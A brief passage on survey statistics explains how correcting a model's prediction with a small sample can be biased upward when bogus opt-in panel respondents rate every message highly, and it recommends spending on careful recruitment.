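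Finally, the correction pulls the estimate toward the answers of the people in the sample. If bogus respondents in an opt-in panel give every message a high rating, the corrected estimate will be too high, even if the model's original prediction was right. An agency that can afford only a few hundred people should therefore spend its money on recruiting them well.
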